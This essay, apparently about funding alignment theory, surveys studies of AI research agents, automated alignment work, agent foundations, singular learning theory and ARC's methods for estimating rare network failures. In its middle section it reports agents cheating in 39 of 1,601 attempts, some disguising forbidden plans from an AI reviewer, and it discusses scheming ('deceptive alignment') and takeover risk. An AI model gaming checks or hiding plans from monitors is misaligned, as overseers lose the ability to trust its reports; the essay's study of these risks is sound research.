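Kirgis and colleagues studied research that is harder to score. They took a central question from each of two unpublished papers, so that the answers couldn't be looked up, and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and a separate budget for experiments.

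The agents debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The graders rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had started with ideas much like the original researchers', but gave up their most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests failed. In the project on tables, the agent tried a handful of possible signals, found that none worked and argued that no such signal could exist. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for faults that the human graders later named too. The agents added caveats instead of starting again, though each had more than half of its $3,000 left.

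Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the core team's scepticism could have affected the design. But when they gave GPT-5.6 Sol one of the questions, it had most of the same problems. Their collaborators also hadn't been uniformly pessimistic. Before the experiment, 12 of them estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and the median was 30 per cent. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen.

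Models do much better when they have a fixed target. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, an AI method that made one component of the protein-folding program AlphaFold run over 15 per cent faster than the best human versions. Experts said its strategy was similar to that of the best people, "but executed better". The essay also describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people contributed Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights that cut training time by 21 per cent. When the company Prime Intellect had agents work on a version of the contest, the changes that helped were refinements, such as limiting the size of updates and keeping the step size high for longer. All of these changes, including Muon, improve how neural networks are trained or run.

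*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* argues that models can produce new knowledge, not just refinements or recombined training data. It compares reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to natural selection, because a model generates many variations blindly and training keeps the ones that work. Its example is GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

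If that is right, a neural network could in principle find its own replacement. But selection finds better ideas only if the test scores them higher. A new kind of AI would probably perform worse than mature deep learning at first, as neural networks themselves performed worse than rival methods on many tasks for decades. Agents that keep only what scores highest would discard it. Kirgis's agents abandoned their boldest ideas after a few poor results, even though they weren't following a fixed score.

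### Whether AI could do the new theory when people need it

A funder can accept that deep learning will likely have a successor and still refuse to fund alignment theory for it now. The funder might argue that an AI that can invent a new way to build minds can also work out how to align them.

The best evidence for this comes from mathematics, especially the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions that the proof came via Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If AI can do that, a theorem about ideal agents that would take a mathematician three years might soon take a few days of computing, and a funder who pays for the three years may be buying a result that will soon be almost free.

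AI has also made progress on alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce in small open models. These included deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each for about half an hour on one GPU and read one another's results.

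Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents' score was the geometric mean of their progress on those tests. A method that closed 40 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on one test and 10 per cent on another would score √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20 per cent. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero overall. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and also worked on larger models and on a test the agents never saw.

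For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the best AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

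Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the model's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent. The released version scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. Of the results discussed here, this comes closest to showing that AI can align its successor, but the successor was another language model. Sonnet 5 had also been told which ten failures to look for and how its work would be scored.

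Nobody would have tests like these for a new kind of AI, because nobody would have seen how it fails. There would also be little published research on it, and Chen and colleagues' agents plainly relied on such research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods were versions of one approach, built on published work. When the agents were stopped from reviewing earlier research, their best score on sycophancy fell from 29 to 21 per cent, though this was a single run and is only suggestive.

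Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. They cite a 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which argues that automating such research can be dangerous because people with flawed judgement won't notice the AI's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, a co-founder of Resolution, co-wrote the paper.

### Solving a problem and choosing one

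Much of alignment theory has no exact problem statement like the one the Riemann hypothesis has had since 1859. Researchers still disagree about what it means for a system to have a goal or to accept correction, and a theorem that uses the wrong definition can be useless even though it is true.

Suppose a theorist spends four months choosing definitions, five months proving a theorem and one month checking whether it applies to any system that people might build. If AI cuts the proof to a day, the project still takes about five months, down from ten. AI can greatly speed up this kind of theory only if it can also choose the definitions, or at least tell good ones from bad.

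Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a related skill, judging research proposals, in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers to rate them. They built a test from 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had confidently rated one proposal well above the other. Other researchers agreed with that choice an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

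Even Fable 5's result could be luck. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored about 60. Fable 5 improved from 48 per cent to 60 when it reasoned for longer, which suggests it wasn't all luck. But Opus 5, a later model, did no better than chance, so newer models weren't clearly improving at this kind of judgement.

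One especially relevant mistake was that the models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Baig and colleagues had told them not to focus on this and had asked which research was worth doing. On 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question, the models improved by 17 percentage points when the researchers hid the question.

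People also find it hard to choose between research proposals. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used little computation and couldn't search the web. The proposals were for experiments, so the study doesn't directly measure judgement about theory. Theory is probably no easier to judge, though, since it can take years to discover that a theoretical idea is bad.

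Anthropic found a similar weakness in a newer model. In a biology exercise, Claude Mythos 5.2 was very useful for reviewing literature and running calculations but overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

This gap may close. Any AI that had invented a better way to build AI would already have shown good judgement about which ideas to pursue, so today's low scores don't prove that it would fail at alignment theory. But it could be good at designing AI and bad at alignment theory. Engineers can find out whether a new design performs better by running it, but they can't safely test a theory of alignment by building a superintelligence and seeing what happens. Chen and colleagues expect AI to improve alignment more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Competition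 could also leave too little time for the theory, even if AI were able to do it.

### Paying for ways to check AI-made theory

People have good reason to get better at checking alignment theory, whether or not AI can do most of it. If AI is good at theory, it will soon produce far more than people can read. If it is good at proofs but bad at choosing problems, it will produce many correct theorems, some of which answer the wrong question.

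Lean can't detect when a theorem answers the wrong question. Suppose an AI proves that a system will never take an irreversible action, but its definition of "action" leaves out persuading a person to take one. Lean will accept the proof, so somebody has to notice the gap. A funder could pay theorists to collect test cases that a good definition must handle. It could also pay for experiments that plant errors in AI-written theory and measure how often reviewers find them, or for a version of *TASTE* about theory.

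Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and had another AI compare the paper with the code. They still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including some in which the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. These checks were possible because a method for training a small model comes with code and a score. Theory about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet would have neither, so checking it would depend much more on people who understood the subject.

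Such people take years to train, which is a reason to pay some of them to work on unlinked theory now, even if AI will eventually prove the theorems. Current models seem least able to supply the part of theory they would need most, a clear statement of an unsolved problem. This strengthens Vladimir Nesov's argument that incomplete research agendas are worth having because AI can continue them.

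## Must a theory be about neural networks to help align them?

A theory can help people understand neural networks without being about them. For example, a theory of prediction that physicists introduced in 1989 correctly described what goes on inside a small transformer in 2024. So step 2 of the argument, that alignment theory with no link to deep learning won't help align it, is doubtful as a general rule, though it may still be true of most such theory. The known successes are mainly confirmed predictions about very small networks, and people remember them because they worked.

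### Four cases for studying ideal agents

Defenders of HRAD, MIRI's programme on ideal reasoners, have often been unclear about how it would make AI safer. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, separated four cases for it:

- Incidental utility: the research teaches people something useful about AI safety, whether or not other research would teach them more.
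- Deconfusion: people are confused about what minds, agents and good reasoning are, and they need to be less confused before they can align advanced AI.
- Precise specification: researchers can find a theory of rationality exact enough to build a safe advanced AI from the ground up.
- Prediction: researchers can find a theory exact enough to foresee roughly how any AI system will act, however people built it.

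Precise specification requires a theory that covers at least one advanced system, while prediction requires a far more ambitious theory that covers all of them. Every case for this research except incidental utility includes the claim that people can't align smarter-than-human AI without it. A funder can reject that claim and still think the research is worth some money.

If advanced AI is a neural network, precise specification is much less useful, because instructions for building another kind of system help only if developers give up on networks. In 2016, MIRI hoped that theory might persuade them to do so.

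The case for using theory to predict AI systems still holds, because a theory of every AI system has to cover neural networks too. John Wentworth, one of the theorists the Long-Term Future Fund supported, defends it by comparing the theory he wants to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate everything about a gas from quantum mechanics, but in practice they need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest. It's fair to ask someone with this aim for a link to deep learning, because a theory meant to predict any agent should eventually predict something about the ones that already exist.

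Deconfusion also remains useful for aligning neural networks, and it doesn't need exact equations. MIRI compared trying to align AI without it to trying to send a rocket to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. In a more modest example from 2019, Evan Hubinger, MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues distinguished the goal that developers train a system for from the goal it ends up pursuing. They also described scheming, under the name "deceptive alignment". They proved no theorem about it, but AI companies have since run experiments on language models to look for such behaviour. The analysis was about trained systems, so a funder who required a link to deep learning could have funded it. It also overlaps with the standard HRAD problem of how an agent can make sure that its own parts share its goals.

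Critics doubt that reducing confusion is enough. Richard Ngo pointed out that research on machine learning reduces confusion too. Rohin Shah argued that MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to build further layers of theory or engineering on. If four steps lead from an idea about agency to a training method, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 24 per cent.

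Critics and defenders disagreed partly because they had different cases in mind. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction case, although some critics, including Dewey, seemed to be answering it. Dewey's main evidence was that exact theories of ideal reasoning had not helped with real systems. This is strong evidence against precise specification but weaker evidence against deconfusion, which is closer to what Soares defended in his reply to Dewey.

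Some people also worry that HRAD could do harm by helping people build more capable AI. Wei Dai gave this as a reason for stopping work on decision theory. The danger is presumably greater for theory that applies to deep learning, since companies could use it immediately. Funders who require theory to apply to deep learning may therefore be selecting for the riskier research.

### If neural networks can't be aligned

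The MIRI researchers who doubted that anyone could align prosaic AGI thought people had to understand intelligence much more deeply before building AGI. If they are right, step 3 of the argument fails along with step 2, because theory about neural networks wouldn't help align them either.

As described above, Christiano answered that such a claim is very hard to establish but that strong evidence for it would be valuable, because people would then know they couldn't build prosaic AGI first and catch up on alignment afterwards.

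A funder who accepts Christiano's answer should want someone to look for that evidence. Requiring alignment theory to be about neural networks doesn't rule out this work, since a proof that gradient descent can't reliably produce an aligned system would meet the requirement.

Theory that isn't about networks can also provide useful evidence. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble any program so thoroughly that an efficient observer learns nothing from the code beyond how the program behaves. If somebody scrambled a network's weights this way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. The cryptographers' belief doesn't imply that ordinary training scrambles anything, but ARC changed its plan for aligning neural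 networks because of an idea about programs in general, which is the kind of help that step 2 rules out.

The claim that prosaic AGI can't be aligned is a weak reason to fund agent foundations, even for someone who believes it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has since written that he doesn't expect a clever theory to solve the problem either. He thinks people should stop developing advanced AI and find ways to make humans more intelligent first.

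In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects people to have months or years, but probably not decades, to find alternatives, so he wants some people to work on them now.

### Two older theories that fit neural networks

Swapping two neurons in a layer of a neural network, along with all their connections, leaves the function it computes unchanged. Different parameter settings can therefore give the same predictions, which many statistical methods assume cannot happen. Sumio Watanabe began developing singular learning theory for models with this property in the late 1990s.

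The theory describes an ideal learner that considers every setting of the weights and judges each by how well it explains the data. With n examples, this learner favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of

n × error + λ × log n

The learning coefficient, λ, measures a solution's complexity. It is low when a large range of nearby settings works almost equally well. The learner settles on the solution with the lowest total of n × error + λ ln n, where n is the number of examples. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.11 and a λ of 5, while a complicated one has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 50. With 10,000 examples, the totals are about 1,146 and 1,461, so the simple solution has the lower total. With 100,000, they are about 11,058 and 10,576, and the learner has switched to the complicated one. The switch happens at around 49,000 examples. If real training does something similar,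 a network that has looked safe for a long time could change quite suddenly.

Gradient descent isn't this ideal learner, so experiments have to test whether the theory applies to real training. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues repeatedly estimated the learning coefficient while training a two-layer transformer on text. Its rises and falls divided training into stages, which matched changes in what the network could do. Early on, the network learned which words tend to follow which, and later it learned to continue patterns from earlier in the text.

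This is a real result about a trained network, but it describes how a small model develops and doesn't make one safer. It is also little evidence about theory with no link to neural networks, because Watanabe had small neural networks in mind from early on. It does show that a link can take a long time to become useful, since about 25 years passed before researchers used the theory to follow a language model's training.

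Computational mechanics is a better test of step 2, because it came from physics. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced it in 1989 to work out what an observer has to remember about a system's past to predict its future as well as possible. Imagine a machine that switches between hidden states and prints a letter at each step. The observer can't see the state, but can give each one a probability and revise it after every letter. Suppose states A and B are equally likely, A prints the letter x 90 per cent of the time and B prints it 50 per cent of the time. After an x, the probability that the machine was in state A is

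0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 64 per cent

With three hidden states, the observer's beliefs at any moment correspond to a point in a triangle. For some machines, the points for all possible sequences of letters form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Adam Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next letter produced by such a machine. If the network had learned to predict as an ideal observer does, the fractal should appear somewhere in its internal activity. They found it in 2024 using a linear projection. In another experiment, the network represented differences that didn't affect the next letter but would matter for later ones.

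Here a theory that wasn't about transformers predicted a surprising and very specific fact about one. The main limitation is that Shai's team knew exactly how its machine worked, and the machine had only three hidden states. Nobody has such a description of the process that produces human writing, so researchers can't simply repeat the experiment on a leading language model.

### ARC's attempt to predict rare failures

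ARC's theory also started outside deep learning. Mathematicians often guess an answer by treating things as independent until they find a reason not to, which is how they estimate how common twin primes should be. In 2022 ARC set out to make this way of guessing precise, hoping to use it to predict what a neural network will do before observing it.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose words or word fragments that a model produces on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and measured how well different methods could estimate those probabilities. They found the true values by running about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

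The theory-inspired method divides the network's internal state on each run into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. That turns 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion imaginary ones, enough to catch events far too rare to show up in the real runs. The method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the rare output, did better than both.

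Wu and Hilton remained interested in the less successful approach. A search fails when the dangerous inputs are too hard to find, and developers essentially already train models on the inputs that searches find. ARC wants a method that still works when nobody can find an example of the failure.

Their ranking may depend partly on how they scored the methods. Importance sampling often found no trigger for the rarest outputs and gave an estimate of zero, which their scoring rule couldn't handle, so they adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in real use. They propose a score that can handle zeros, and a new method that uses the network's internal activity to break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example,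 if there are eight successive levels and one in ten of the cases that reach each level passes it, the event has a probability of one in 100 million.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the strongest older one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, ARC's 2024 method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu attribute the overestimates to the assumption that the two parts are independent. Their results support ARC's interest in looking inside the network but count against the independence assumption, which came from ARC's theory.

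By then ARC had moved to much simpler networks, as Jacob Hilton explains in his talk *Low probability estimation*. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does, by reasoning from the network's structure. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate the three probabilities separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get one in 10^18. Someone who only watches for catastrophes needs about 10^18 samples.

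In 2026 ARC reached this goal for wide networks that nobody has trained, whose weights are random. Its algorithm starts with averages and other statistics of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate the matching statistics for each layer in turn. A single neuron shows the idea. Suppose it multiplies two independent inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If each input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and

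average output = 5 / √(2π) ≈ 2

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes methods for estimating a neural network's behavior without running it. According to the paper, the saving in computation over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best methods sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. Some also gave fairly accurate estimates for events 100 times too rare for sampling to catch.

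These methods break down as networks get deeper, so ARC launched a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes to improve on them. *A technique census of Phase 1*, one contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that refined forms of sampling beat methods like ARC's on networks 32 layers deep. ARC's method was 46 times better than sampling at four layers but only 1.3 times better at 32. The top entrants published nothing, so their methods might not fit this pattern. A second phase, with wider, shallower networks, closed to submissions in October, as AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) had announced.

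Trained networks are the bigger obstacle. Training creates structure that the algorithm doesn't account for, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) suggests that finding it will probably require a record of how the network was trained. ARC has partial results for a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. One of its researchers writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

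Christiano, ARC's director, gives it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent, a reduction he considers exceptional for one organisation. Both estimates come from a post inviting people to apply for jobs at ARC.

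In 2025, Open Philanthropy set a strict rule that theory about inductive biases must hold for real networks. The 2024 experiments would have met such a rule much better than the 2026 theorem. But ARC learned more once it stopped insisting on trained language models. It credits its progress to having a definite standard to beat, and untrained networks were enough to provide one.

### Logical induction and the theories nobody remembers

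Logical induction, MIRI's method for pricing mathematical statements in an imaginary market, succeeded as mathematics. MIRI (2016) reported that it came directly out of two papers that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had marked down, so reviewers who judge theory one paper at a time can miss what it will lead to. Other theorists have since extended the idea from beliefs to decisions. But ten years later, it doesn't seem to have an established use in training or inspecting neural networks.

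One reason is that the theorem guarantees sensible prices eventually, with no useful limit on how long they will take. It also shows only that some algorithm has this property, and a trained network may not. Researchers could test a language model for something similar by asking how confident it is in thousands of mathematical statements and checking whether a simple betting strategy would make money from its answers. But they already check whether models' confidence matches how often they are right, and they came up with that test without logical induction.

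Ten years may be too little time to judge a theory. The transformer was invented 28 years after computational mechanics, and Shai's experiment came seven years after that. But this example offers little reassurance to a funder who expects transformative AI within a decade.

The few successes and one failure among these cases also don't show how often such theories turn out to apply to neural networks. Computational mechanics is a well-known example because it worked, and hardly anybody writes about the theories from 1989 that turned out to have nothing to do with transformers. If 100 equally promising theories existed and five later fitted neural networks, someone looking back from neural networks would find only the five.

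The five results that MIRI submitted to Open Philanthropy in 2016 are a fairer sample, because they were chosen before anyone knew the outcome. None of them seems to have been used in deep learning. But they all came from one institute and four were about the same subject, so they are hardly independent trials. Shallow Review lists nine current theory agendas, on topics from AI systems that modify themselves to how minds form concepts. To collect better evidence, a funder could ask each group what it expects to contribute to work on neural networks, then check the answers in five years.

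### How theorists changed course

MIRI tried to meet the demand for work on machine learning early on. The first Open Philanthropy grant covered a new machine learning agenda as well as agent foundations. Jessica Taylor and colleagues published the agenda in 2016. Its eight problems included how a system can notice that its training examples leave an instruction ambiguous, and how to build a system that pursues a goal without taking it to extremes. MIRI largely set the agenda aside in 2017, after several of the people most involved had moved on. Researchers elsewhere took up some of the same problems. Krakovna, for example, studied how to stop AI systems from causing unnecessary side effects.

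MIRI then began a new line of research, mostly in private, and reported at the end of 2020 that this research had largely failed. In early 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It turned to persuading governments and the public to halt the development of more powerful AI, and its agent foundations team left that year. MIRI's change of direction is poor evidence that theory has to be about neural networks, because MIRI had become pessimistic about all technical alignment work.

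PIBBSS, which helps academics from other fields work on AI safety, moved towards experiments without giving up on theory. Nora Ammann, its former leader, explained why in the discussion under *Why I funded PIBBSS*. After two years, Ammann wasn't entirely happy with PIBBSS's research. Many theoretical ideas had seemed compelling but led nowhere, because the theorists had no real-world evidence of which ideas to pursue or whether they were making progress. Ammann still wanted research that starts from theory, as long as it found ways to make testable predictions about a real system. PIBBSS also began to include some people who do machine learning experiments. Ammann thought they should make up 10 to 15 per cent of each group of fellows, and worried that the organisation would lose something essential if they made up more than 20 per cent.

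Kidd had warned in the post that a move into mainstream interpretability would be a mistake, because the field needs a home for "weird ideas". Lucas Teixeira, the research director, answered that new concepts were still PIBBSS's central focus. He preferred quick feedback from today's deep learning systems to the traditional route in agent foundations, which goes from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. But he didn't think his own taste should decide everything PIBBSS supports, particularly after MIRI's change of direction.

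Adam Scholl questioned Teixeira's reading of history. He agreed that most work that founded a new field had involved some kind of evidence, but said it was often a kind that other scientists of the time wouldn't have recognised. He found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon describing their work as dependent on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Teixeira replied that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't benefited from the industrial advances around them. He said his real objection was to the idea that theorists need long periods of philosophy before they look at any evidence.

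Sadi Carnot's work supports both of them. In 1824 he asked how much work a steam engine could possibly get from a given amount of heat. He analysed an ideal engine that nobody could build, and his conclusion holds for every heat engine, whatever it runs on. In modern terms,

highest possible efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 400 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most 25 per cent of that heat into work. Carnot didn't need to test his theory on the latest engine, which is Scholl's point. But he was trying to explain machines that were already at work all around him, and without them he might never have asked the question.

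### What a theorist can be asked to show

The strictest demand is that a theory make a prediction about trained networks. This is reasonable for a theory meant to describe them, such as singular learning theory, and testing the prediction needn't take much compute, since Shai's test used a very small transformer. The demand makes less sense for a theory about systems that rewrite themselves, because experiments on networks that don't do this can't test it.

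A funder could instead ask for a plan for getting from the theory to trained networks, including the point at which the theorist would admit that the plan had failed. ARC plans to start with random networks, move on to trained ones and then to realistic inputs, and finally train a model so that its estimated chance of catastrophe is low. Parts of this plan are still missing. The ARC researcher who set it out couldn't explain how one optional part, which would detect when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons, might work. But Christiano thinks that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to 12 months. It is fair to ask for a plan like this from most theorists who want several years of funding. Applicants may learn to write plans that merely sound plausible, so the funder should pay most attention to the first step and its date.

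Some theorists can offer neither a prediction nor a route, only a reason to think that their result holds for any capable system. That can be enough, depending on the kind of result. Carnot's limit covers every heat engine, so nobody needed a separate argument for diesel engines. Some results about learning are general in the same way. In the earlier password example, a single wrong guess would lock out a neural network like any other learner. A theorist with a result like this only has to show that its assumptions fit the situations AI systems will face.

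"Logical Induction" shows only that a certain kind of good reasoner is possible. A theorist who wants funding for such a result should explain how developers could give a neural network that reasoner's properties, or how they could tell whether the network already has them.
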